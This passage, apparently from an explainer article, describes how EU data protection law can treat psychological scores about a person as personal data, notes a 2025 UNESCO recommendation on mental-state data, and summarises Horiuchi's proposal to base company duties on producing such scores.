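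EU data protection law is broader. Horiuchi explains that it can treat a psychological score linked to a person as personal data and as profiling, whatever the score is based on. The law has no special category for inferred mental states, but stricter rules can apply if a score reveals something about health, as an estimate of depression might. In 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, issued a recommendation, also non-binding, that countries consider treating as sensitive all data that allow inferences about mental states.

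Horiuchi proposes basing a company's duties on whether it produces a score about someone's mind and what it does with that score. Invasive methods such as brain implants would carry extra duties. An employer could then no longer avoid the rules by switching from cameras to chat logs.
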